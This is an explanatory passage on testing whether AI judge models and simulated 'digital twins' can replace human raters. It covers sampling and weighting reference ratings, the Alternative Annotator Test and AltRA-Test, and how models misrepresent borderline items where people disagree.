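Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had GPT-4.1 simulate each participant as a "digital twin", using that person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article.

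Accuracy depended on the distance between the twin's answer and the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one sixth of the scale, so it scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748 and models given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, so the 500 questions added almost nothing to accuracy. Random answers averaged 0.629.

The full data did help somewhat in telling people apart. The correlation between twins and people, which shows whether people who scored higher than others also had higher-scoring twins, rose from 0.15 with demographics to a still weak 0.20 with the full data. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their estimates of averages were typically off by about as much as estimates from ten people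 chosen at random.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in a version since updated with Claude Opus 5.5, reports much better results. An AI interviewer spoke for about two hours each with 1,052 US adults, who also completed surveys. The model then predicted answers it hadn't seen from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The spread column gives the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the people's own answers, so 1 would mean equal spread.

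| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.70 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

Rich data closed more than half the distance between the simulation's demographic result and people's own consistency. It also reduced unfairness between political groups, narrowing the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 7.9 points to 5.2. That matches the gap in how consistently those groups answered when retested. Some other gaps did not shrink, and the one by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

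The first two rows show how a match rate can mislead someone validating a rater. Demographic personas matched about as many answers as a rule that gives everyone the same answer, so their 60% match rate was no evidence that they captured individual views. Park and colleagues also point out that even accurate predictions for individuals can understate how much a population varies.

The two studies differ in how closely the test questions resembled the data used to build the twins. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues used new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, where past answers helped less. A newer model may also explain some of the difference, though Peng and colleagues tried several others, including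 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Park and colleagues also found no benefit from the richer data in economic games with real money, where an interview reveals less about what someone will do.

Both results fit the view that twins work best on questions close to the ones used to build them. Although neither study tested this, a twin built from a person's past safety ratings might therefore rate similar replies reasonably well, but one built from a life story alone should not be expected to.

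There is commercial interest in twins too. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a start-up based on the earlier twin research by Park's team, has raised $100 million. Building twins still requires people. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of questions, so a team with a single rating task may be better off spending that money on human ratings.

Models have a stronger record at predicting how averages shift. According to an article from QUT, an Australian university, a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 US experiments involving almost 120,000 people. Park and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 across five experiments, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. So a team may learn from a simulation which of two messages works better but still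 get the size of the difference badly wrong.

### Collecting the reference sample

Since published results transfer poorly, a team needs human ratings of its own items. It should draw those items at random from the material the simulated rater will handle. The human raters should receive the same instructions and answer options as the model, work independently, and not see the model's ratings. The team should keep every individual rating as well as the majority vote.

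At least three people should rate each item. If only two do and they disagree, the team can't tell which rating is unusual. With three, the team can compare each person with the others, and then compare the model with the same people. But three are too few to show how a population divides. If 60% of people would call a reply safe and 40% unsafe, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, making the item look uncontroversial. With five raters, that falls to 9%. To estimate the 60% figure to within about 10 percentage points, a team needs roughly 90 people to rate that item. A project that aims to measure how opinions are spread should therefore collect many ratings on fewer items.

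About 100 items is a sensible minimum. If a model matches the human majority on 80 of them, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and 400 items would halve it. Adding raters to the same 100 items makes the human standard more reliable, but it doesn't test the model on more items. The minimum is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Detecting a three-point difference, for example, takes far more items.

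Where groups matter, the minimums apply to each group. If a fifth of users are 65 or over and the team picks three raters at random for each item, about 51% of items will have no older rater. The team should recruit three older and three younger users for each item, which means 600 ratings for 100 items. It should choose the groups before seeing any results, because someone who searches dozens of combinations will find an alarming gap by chance. Raters should state their own group, and the team should store that information securely and separately from their names.

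### Adding borderline items and restoring the mix

Borderline items may be rare, so a random sample can contain too few to test. Before people rate the items, the team can add likely borderline ones, such as replies on which two judge models disagree or which a staff member marks as doubtful on a quick reading. This screen will miss some, since both models can make the same mistake, so the team also has to sample items that look clear.

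The extra items distort the overall result unless the team weights them:

weight = share of the real material ÷ share of the sample

Suppose the screen marks 10% of a chatbot's replies as possibly borderline. The team samples 100 of those and 100 of the rest, then counts how often a judge model agrees with the majority of human raters.

| Type of reply | Share of real replies | Share of sample | Weight | Matches |
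|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently clear | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 95 of 100 |
| Possibly borderline | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 60 of 100 |

Without weights, agreement is (95 + 60) ÷ 200 = 77.5%, which makes the judge look worse than it would be in use. With weights, it is

(95 × 1.8 + 60 × 0.2) ÷ 200 = 91.5%

The team should report the 60% beside the 91.5%, because the overall figure doesn't show the weakness on possibly borderline replies. A purely random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 of these replies, giving a margin of error of about 21 points on their agreement rate. With 100 of them, the margin is about 10 points. The margin on the overall figure is about 4 points in both cases.

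The weights must follow the screen's original categories. If three people split on a reply the screen classed as clear, it keeps its weight of 1.8. Moving it to the borderline group would overstate the judge's performance on clear items, and the weights would no longer match the 90% and 10% shares.

The same formula applies to people. If half the raters of the pill reply are 65 or over, the unweighted share who call it unsafe is 55%. Giving younger raters a weight of 1.6 and older ones 0.4 brings the share back to 40%, the figure for all users. This works only if the older people who took part resemble those who didn't, and weighting can't represent a group that has no raters. Weights also can't correct wrong answers. Morris and colleagues weighted their simulated people to match census figures, and the results for party groups were still off by more than 10 points.

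## Testing whether a simulated rater can take a human's place

Once a team has a reference sample, it can measure how often a judge model matches the majority vote. If the model matches it 77% of the time, the team still can't tell whether the model can replace a human rater, because it doesn't know how often a human rater would match it.

### Why accuracy has no known ceiling

People don't match the majority perfectly either. Suppose five people rate every item, and a sixth person from the same population rates them too. How often the sixth person matches the majority depends on how much people in that population agree with each other.

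| Share of people who would give the more common answer | Accuracy of a sixth person against the majority of five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 60% | 54% |

A judge that is 77% accurate is far worse than a person on the first task and as good as one on the second. On the third, even a judge that is 60% accurate would do better than a typical person.

The problem shows up in real data. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) asked GPT-4o to label the relationship between pairs of words, such as "shark" and "sharp", using 16 categories. It matched the human majority on only 38% of items but passed their replacement test, because two people agreed with each other 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues introduced, but it failed the test there, even with a more lenient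 margin.

Scoring both the model and each person against the panel's majority favors the person, whose own vote helped to form that majority. If 80% of people would give the more common answer, a member of a three-person panel matches the panel's majority 84% of the time, while an equally good outsider matches it 74% of the time. The model is an outsider, so in this example it would look ten percentage points worse than a person even if its ratings were just as good. A fair test has to exclude each person's own vote from the standard used to score them.

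### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test by Calderon and colleagues does this for each person in turn.

1. At least three people rate the same items, and so does the model. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The team sets one person aside, say Ann. For each item, it works out what share of the remaining people gave the same rating as the model, and what share gave the same rating as Ann. On a numerical scale, it uses the distance between ratings instead.
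3. The model earns a point if its share is at least as high as Ann's, and Ann earns a point if hers is at least as high as the model's. A tie gives both a point.
4. The team subtracts a margin from Ann's proportion of points, because the model is cheaper. It then uses a paired t-test to check whether the model's proportion is significantly above what remains. If so, the model beats Ann.
5. The team repeats this for every person, with a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. The share of people the model beats is its winning rate, and a rate of 0.5 or more is a pass.

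The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

Suppose Ann, a pharmacist, and two colleagues each rated the same 100 chatbot replies. Ann matches her colleagues better than the model does on 18 replies, the model matches them better on 12, and the other 70 are ties. Ties count for both, so Ann scores 88% and the model 82%. Under the expert margin, the test only has to show that the model is less than 20 percentage points behind. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006, low enough even after the correction, so the model counts as beating Ann even though she was the closer match more often.

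If the three raters were crowdworkers who gave the same ratings, the margin would be 10 points and the p-value about 0.23, so the model would lose.

The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the margin exceeded 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. They justify a larger margin for experts by the cost of hiring them, and also suggest considering the harm mistakes could cause. For medical advice, the expense of hiring pharmacists supports a larger margin, but the risk that a wrong "safe" could hurt someone supports a smaller one. A team testing a model for this use should probably set the margin below the rule of thumb, and it should choose the margin before seeing any results.

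A failed test doesn't prove that the model is worse than people. The test starts by assuming that the model is worse by more than the margin, so a good model can fail because the sample is too small. With a margin of 0.1, the models that eventually passed typically needed 100 to 150 items.

When six models from 2024 were tested on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset, so each criterion needs its own test. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour criteria, such as counting the colours present, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

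A simulated rater can pass the test undeservedly when most items have the same rating. When experts judged whether summaries were consistent with their articles, the majority rating was the top score of 5 for 89% of the summaries. A model that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass without assessing the summaries at all. Weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority rating is corrects this, because it gives the few inconsistent summaries as much influence as the many consistent ones. Anyone screening for harmful replies needs the same adjustment when those replies are rare.

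Published studies already use the test, and researchers sometimes read too much into the results. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, reports a winning rate of 1.0 on 58 items where the human raters had an average kappa of only 0.29. Calderon and colleagues warn that a pass is less reliable when people agree so weakly, and they recommend smaller margins and more items. On a second task, with 29 items, the model and all three people agreed perfectly. *From Directions to Regions* concludes from that pass that the model is "statistically indistinguishable" from people, but the test only checks that the model isn't much worse.

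### Swapping the model into a panel

A test of whether a model is indistinguishable from people has to look for differences in both directions. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) proposed a Statistical Turing Test that does this. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, replaces each person in turn with the model, and tests whether alpha stays within a set distance of its original value. A model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on judgments of political claims (p = 0.155). On the political claims, the test couldn't confirm that the model was equivalent to people, which is a weaker result than finding a difference.

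Both tests need the same people to rate all the items, or at least a large share of them. This is often impractical because crowdworkers may stop after a few items, and many datasets don't record who gave which rating. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced AltRA-Test, which removes this requirement. All three designers of the Alternative Annotator Test also worked on AltRA-Test.

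AltRA-Test repeats a comparison, typically 300 times. Each round draws a new sample of items from the reference sample, so some items appear twice and others not at all. It picks three human ratings for each item and calculates their alpha, *R_h*. Then it replaces one of the three with the model's rating and calculates alpha again, *R_m*. The difference, *R_m* − *R_h*, is negative if the model's ratings made the panel less consistent.

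The test allows a small loss:

margin = *c*(*k_c*/*k*)(1 − *R_h*)

Here *k* is the number of ratings per item in the panel, and *k_c* = 3 is the panel size for which the researchers calibrated *c*. The default *c* of 0.1 lets disagreement grow by at most a tenth. The fraction *k_c*/*k* shrinks the margin for larger panels, because replacing one rating in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three. The last term widens the margin on tasks where people disagree more.

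Each round adds the margin to the difference. The model passes if the fifth percentile of these sums is above zero, which means the loss stayed within the margin in about 95% of rounds.

For example, human agreement is 0.60 in SummEval, a set of expert ratings of news summaries, so the margin is 0.1 × (3/3) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04.

| Judge | Agreement after the swap | Change | Change plus margin | Fifth percentile | Result |
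|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.05 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.01 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.02 | below −0.02 | Fail |

GPT-5.6 Terra fails because its loss exceeds the margin, and collecting more items would not change that unless its true agreement is higher than its agreement in the sample. Flash-Lite's average loss is within the margin, but sampling error is large enough to push the fifth percentile below zero. Flash-Lite might pass with more items.

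The margin is a little more lenient than it looks, because replacing one of three raters with the model changes only two of the panel's three pairs. The panel's agreement would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 only if the model's agreement with each remaining person were roughly 0.54.

The test also covers replacing only one person in a panel, whereas a team that adopts a simulated rater usually drops the whole panel. Suppose each person gives the correct answer on 80% of items and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then correct on about 90%. A model that is also correct on 80% could pass the test and still produce noticeably worse labels than the panel it replaced.

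### How far to trust the verdict

Omar and colleagues checked AltRA-Test on simulated ratings, for which they knew the correct answers. With 200 items and four possible labels, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of models that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. On tasks with only two labels, it accepted 82% of the better models even with 200 items. So a team that collects "safe" or "unsafe" ratings should plan for more than the 100 items that often suffice elsewhere.

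Real datasets rarely come with known answers, but CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that people sorted into categories, does. The people were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is strong evidence that the test can identify simulated raters as accurate as people, though sorting photographs is very different from judging whether advice is safe.

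In the simulations, AltRA-Test separated better from worse models more reliably than the other two tests. On real ratings, its result matched that of the older Alternative Annotator Test in 68 of 94 cases, and neither test was consistently stricter. On irony detection, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test, while on conversation safety, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Nobody knows which test was right where they disagreed. A team should choose one test in advance, because running both and reporting the more favourable result will pass too many models.

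### Which tasks models pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95 (47%).

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. The table shows the one dataset that every judge passed and the four that none passed, with results for step-by-step prompts.

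| Task | Human agreement | Agreement after the swap, worst to best judge | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All |
| How well a caption fits a photo | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | None |
| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.50 | None |
| Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None |
| Persuasiveness of an argument | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None |

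Even a model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, passed the test on restaurant reviews. In two of the four failures, captions and hate speech, the best judge came close, and the margin for captions is only 0.013 because people agree so well on them. The judges weren't close on loneliness or persuasiveness. The loneliness result also shows that a task can be clear to people and still be too hard for the models.

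Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge overall and passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, passed on 8 of 17, the same as GPT-5.6 Terra.

Changing the prompt sometimes changed the verdict, but rarely made a judge pass if it had been far off. A majority vote over three prompts produced the most passes, 83. Asking for a rating directly produced 75, slightly more than asking for reasoning first. Automated prompt optimisation, which Omar and colleagues tried only on the downloadable models, didn't increase the number of passes. Exceptions included Qwen3-14B, which reached 0.39 on rating the quality of prompts when it answered directly but only 0.15 when it reasoned first, compared with human agreement of 0.37.

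The figure of 95 passes is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results gives each judge several chances to pass by luck. It would be better to choose the prompt using one set of items and run the test on another.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three PhD students apply the same written coding rules to 100 texts from each. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the students considerably less often. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically be preferred when a model and a person disagree, partly because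 these disagreements are concentrated in texts that people also disagree about.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict. The political science tasks were yes-or-no questions with detailed rules, which should suit models, whereas several of Omar and colleagues' datasets ask for judgments of taste or fine gradations. One reason for caution is that Nakamura and colleagues drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. But they report the same main findings on three studies with the original researchers' rules, so GPT-5.5's help is unlikely to explain the result.

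Their argument about precedence has some force against replacement tests in general. All of them treat agreement with people as the standard, so a good model can score lower for avoiding a human mistake. In one simulation by Omar and colleagues, the people shared a tendency towards a particular wrong answer. AltRA-Test accepted 91% of the better models when the model didn't have that tendency, and 100% when it did.

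When a model fails the test, the result doesn't show why. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) looked more closely at the hate speech data, using ratings from nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used Rasch analysis, which separates how hateful a comment is from how strict the rater is and how demanding the question is. The models' ratings put comments in nearly the same order as people's (a rank correlation of 0.92), but content had to be much more extreme before the models would label it as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. A filter built on those answers would let too much through, even though the ranking was good.

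Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models didn't use the answer options for violence in a sensible order, so "strongly agree" was not consistently a higher bar than "agree". Yet alpha among the models on that question was 0.76, so agreement can be high even when the rating scale doesn't work.

### What a pass does not mean

A model can pass the test while ignoring a group's views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose among categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. Such a judge ties with any person who voted with the majority. If a person voted differently, more of the remaining people agree with the judge than with that person. Like a simple count of matches, the test therefore doesn't reward a judge for representing a minority.

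AltRA-Test behaves similarly. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views, in splits ranging from nine to one to an even five to five. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes when their ratings were noisier than people's, but those that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed when it was far outnumbered. In the missed-pill example, where most younger users call the reply safe and most older users don't, a model that answers like a younger user could pass comfortably.

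The *group-wise* variant deals with this by running the test separately on each group's ratings, with at least three per item. Omar and colleagues applied it to DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed the test on everyone's pooled ratings. Of these, only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups, which were defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

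That finding deserves a follow-up but doesn't yet establish that the models misjudge what Latinx people consider unsafe. The models failed narrowly, and with 13 tests even a good model is likely to fail one. Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did, which made their test harder to pass. The fact that three models failed on the same group is some evidence of a real problem, but weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

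A pass also means little when people barely agree, because even random ratings could pass. If random ratings replace one of three human raters, only one pair of raters still agrees beyond chance, and alpha falls to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.60 would drop to 0.20, a loss of 0.40 that far exceeds the margin of 0.04. But an alpha of 0.03 would drop to 0.01, a loss of 0.02 that is well within a margin of 0.097.

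In simulations, random raters never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. They passed 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets are below that threshold. In one, on the quality of synthetic speech, human agreement was 0.05 and all seven judges passed with their best prompts. The totals of 71 and 95 include passes on these datasets, so they overstate how often a model can replace useful human judgment.

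These tests also cannot detect a mistake that people and the model share. Suppose that users rate the missed-pill reply highly because its tone is calm, and the model does too. Neither rating takes into account that doubling some blood-pressure medicines can be dangerous. The model will pass because it agrees with the users, but the label will be wrong. Only a different source of evidence, such as a drug reference, would reveal the mistake.

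The *two-sided* variant of AltRA-Test is for teams that want to keep the natural variation between people. It fails a model that raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. This matters because 49 of the 71 passes came from models that increased the panel's agreement. The increase is a benefit if a team wants the shared judgment, but in a study of how opinions differ, it is a warning sign that the model is reducing those differences. On SummEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement by 0.05, so it would fail a two-sided test with the same margin of 0.04.

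The two-sided variant needs far more data. Omar and colleagues simulated models exactly as noisy as the people and tested them with a slightly wider margin (*c* = 0.125). Only 7% passed with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure on a few hundred items is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from people. A pass doesn't show that the model reproduces the label distribution, because the test uses one model rating per item and checks only the overall level of agreement. A model could disagree with people as often as they disagree with one another, but on different items or always in the same direction.

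## Why borderline cases are misrepresented and how to check them

A replacement test gives one result for a whole set of items, so a model can pass because it does well on the clear items, which often outnumber the rest, and still misrepresent those that people disagree on. This happens for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

### One label in place of a split

Suppose a judge model rates 100 chatbot replies, and for each reply 55% of people would answer "safe" and 45% "unsafe". The judge always gives the majority's answer, so it matches the gold label every time. But it rates all 100 replies safe, while a person would rate 55 safe on average. Rating more replies like these doesn't correct the difference, because the judge always errs toward "safe".

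The total can also be right by accident. Suppose people split 55 to 45 towards "safe" on 50 of the replies and 55 to 45 towards "unsafe" on the other 50. The judge labels 50 replies safe, which matches the human average, but it has still turned 100 narrow splits into 100 definite answers. The error reappears in any subset that leans one way, such as the replies about medicines.

If a project needs only the shared judgment, the majority's answer is enough. The error matters when someone uses the ratings to estimate how many people would object, as with the simulated survey answers that Pew found looked nearly universal.

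### Easy items hide hard ones

An overall figure can hide a judge's weakness on borderline items, as in the earlier weighting example. It can also steer a team the wrong way while it improves its prompt. If a judge matches people on 97% of the easy items, which make up nine tenths of the material, and on 60% of the rest, its overall agreement is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%

If a new prompt raises agreement on easy items to 98% but lowers it to 52% on hard ones, overall agreement is 93.4%, which looks like a small improvement.

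Disagreement is also more common than the "one tenth" in this example. He and colleagues sorted the items in three software benchmarks by how closely the human raters agreed, and on every criterion raters disagreed to some extent on more than a third of the items. When six people rated how well commit messages described a code change, their agreement (alpha) was 0.57 overall. It was 0.76 on messages whose ratings differed by no more than one point, excluding unanimous ones, and only 0.24 on the 45% of messages with a wider spread. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The judge model's performance fell steeply as they agreed less.

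### Questions that allow only one answer

Even a single rater may find two answers reasonable. Someone reading the missed-pill reply might think "safe" is right if the question is about a typical patient and "unsafe" is right if it covers everyone who might read the reply. If the form accepts only one answer, the rater has to pick, and the recorded answer doesn't show that they were unsure.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating could reasonably apply. It distinguishes a *forced choice*, where the rater must select one option, from a *response set*, where the rater selects every option that could reasonably apply. For example, two replies could get identical forced-choice ratings from people who hold very different views.

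| What raters think | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "safe" is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Only "unsafe" is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| Forced choice: "safe" | 60% | 60% |
| Response set includes "unsafe" | 40% | 80% |

For reply B, the forced-choice figure assumes that people who accept both answers pick between them at random:

20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

A moderator who wants to remove any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call unsafe should keep A and remove B. But the two replies look the same in the forced-choice data, so the moderator can't use it to make that decision. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination of answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

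Forcing a single choice can make a good judge look bad. Suppose people who accept both answers usually pick "safe" when forced to choose, while a judge model that also accepts both usually returns "unsafe". Their response sets are identical, but their forced choices usually differ. A second judge whose response set contains only "safe" will usually match the people's forced choices, even though they would also accept "unsafe".

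To test how much this matters when choosing a judge, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. Each model rated each item ten times in both formats. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to model the human response sets using one number per task, the chance that someone who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values for this number, taken from the models' own behaviour. On the fluency of summaries, for example, the models' values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

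The toxicity task tested eight models on online comments. Judged against the modelled response sets, Mistral Small best matched people's keep-or-remove decisions, but it ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the published version of the study, which covers nine models, the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

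The 31% is the largest loss in the study, so it shouldn't be read as typical. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the usual method and the downstream measure picked the same judge. The modelled response sets are a bigger weakness, since real people may not behave as the model assumes, and the model treats every item in a task alike. The study shows convincingly that forced choice can pick the wrong judge, but we won't know how often until someone collects response sets from people at scale.

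The remedies are cheap enough to use anyway. A team designing a new form can add a clearly defined "both are reasonable" option or let raters tick every answer that applies. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and tick-all-that-apply answers on a small subset, then use them to estimate how people convert one into the other. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having tick-all-that-apply answers for every item. Ticking several boxes takes raters more thought, so each rating may cost more.

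### Training that rewards a single right answer

Many recent language models learn to reason through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards them for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Such problems usually have one right answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained this way are worse at predicting how human raters will disagree.

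The study compared the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The five datasets covered hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. The models received the original labelling guidelines and a prompt to consider why people might disagree. In the main comparison, the models estimated what percentage of people would give the positive label.

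Ni and colleagues drew 200 divisive items from each dataset, meaning items on which between a third and a half of the raters had disagreed with the majority. On these items, the reasoning models came closer to the human percentages than the ordinary models did in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Results were mixed on randomly drawn items. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates on divisive items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

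The win rates don't show how large the differences were. Averaging the published results over the five datasets and all model sizes gives the typical error on divisive items.

| Method | Error without examples | Error with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 26 points | 24 points |
| Ordinary model, step by step | 21 points | 24 points |
| Reasoning model | 25 points | 26 points |

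The reasoning models were slightly worse than ordinary models that worked step by step, and about level with ordinary models that answered directly. More importantly, every method did badly. A rule that answered "50%" for every divisive item would have been off by at most 17 points. This comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told which items were divisive, but the purpose was to test whether they could recognise such items.

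Ni and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, but we can roughly estimate how accurate a small panel would be. On an item that splits the population evenly, the share among three randomly chosen people differs from the true figure by 25 percentage points on average, and the share among five differs by 19. By this rough standard, a model's estimate is about as accurate as asking three people, which is of some use but too imprecise for a published poll.

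Ni and colleagues also found a possible reason why the reasoning models struggled. They read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guideline, as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model took into account how people's backgrounds differ. Making the reasoning models reason for longer did not significantly improve their results on divisive items. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the findings need to be checked on current ones.

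In 98% of comparisons on divisive items, asking a model directly for a percentage gave better estimates than running it ten times and counting its answers. But counting was usually better at finding the majority label. Increasing model size also improved identification of the majority label more reliably than it improved estimates of close splits. A team that selects its model and prompt by how often they match the gold label may therefore choose a setup that estimates disagreement poorly.

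### Uncertainty that only weakly follows people's

A model's uncertainty might still be a useful warning if it rises on the items people disagree about. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small downloadable ones) each labelled every comment 40 times at various randomness settings. Including a second dataset of 2,000 sentences, the study collected 640,000 responses.

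For each comment, Inoshita and colleagues calculated the *entropy* of the human labels and of the model's labels. Entropy is zero when every label is the same and rises as the labels spread out. If a model were uncertain about the same comments as people, the two entropies would rise together. Their rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, where 1 means the same ordering. A much smaller model trained on human labels from this dataset reached 0.47.

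The gap between the models' labels and people's also widened as people disagreed more. The models did well on gratitude and love, which people often express in obvious words, and poorly on approval and realisation, which depend on context. Recalibrating the models' outputs with human labels narrowed the overall gap by up to 14%, though the method that worked best for three of the models made the fourth, Qwen3-8B, slightly worse. Qwen3-8B had started with the smallest gap, but mainly because its cautious predictions avoided large errors.

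These correlations would be easier to interpret if the study had included a human comparison. Each comment had so few raters that a second panel would produce different entropies, so even people couldn't reach a correlation of 1. The trained model reached 0.47, so at least that much of the pattern is predictable, and the four models missed much of what they could have captured. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, since Inoshita and colleagues counted repeated answers, which Ni and colleagues found worked less well than asking for a percentage.

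A model's confidence can also mislead readers who mistake it for the share of people who would agree. If 60% of people call the missed-pill reply safe, a model can correctly be 100% confident that the majority would call it safe. Reading that 100% as the share of people who would agree overstates agreement by 40 percentage points.

### The case that the texts are to blame

Many of these studies treat a model's disagreement with people as the model's failure. Nakamura and colleagues, who ran the experiment with 13 models and three PhD students, argue that the cause is often the text or the coding rules, and that people and models have trouble with the same items.

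They set aside one student at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. They then measured how often the models matched the student they had set aside. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed best, the models' average match rate fell from about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed to 0.66 on texts where they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

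The models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that split the students. In the more reliable tasks, two randomly drawn model labels differed 7.5% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% of the time when they split. Crowdworkers also disagreed more on those texts. Since all three groups tended to have trouble with the same texts, the models' errors probably don't come only from defects in the models.

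The best evidence for a common cause comes from changing the instructions. One task asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and the students' alpha was only 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and the students' alpha rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, several to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two older, small models did worse, possibly because the new rules were longer. This was only one task, but it shows that fixing the question can sometimes reduce disagreement that improving the model would not.

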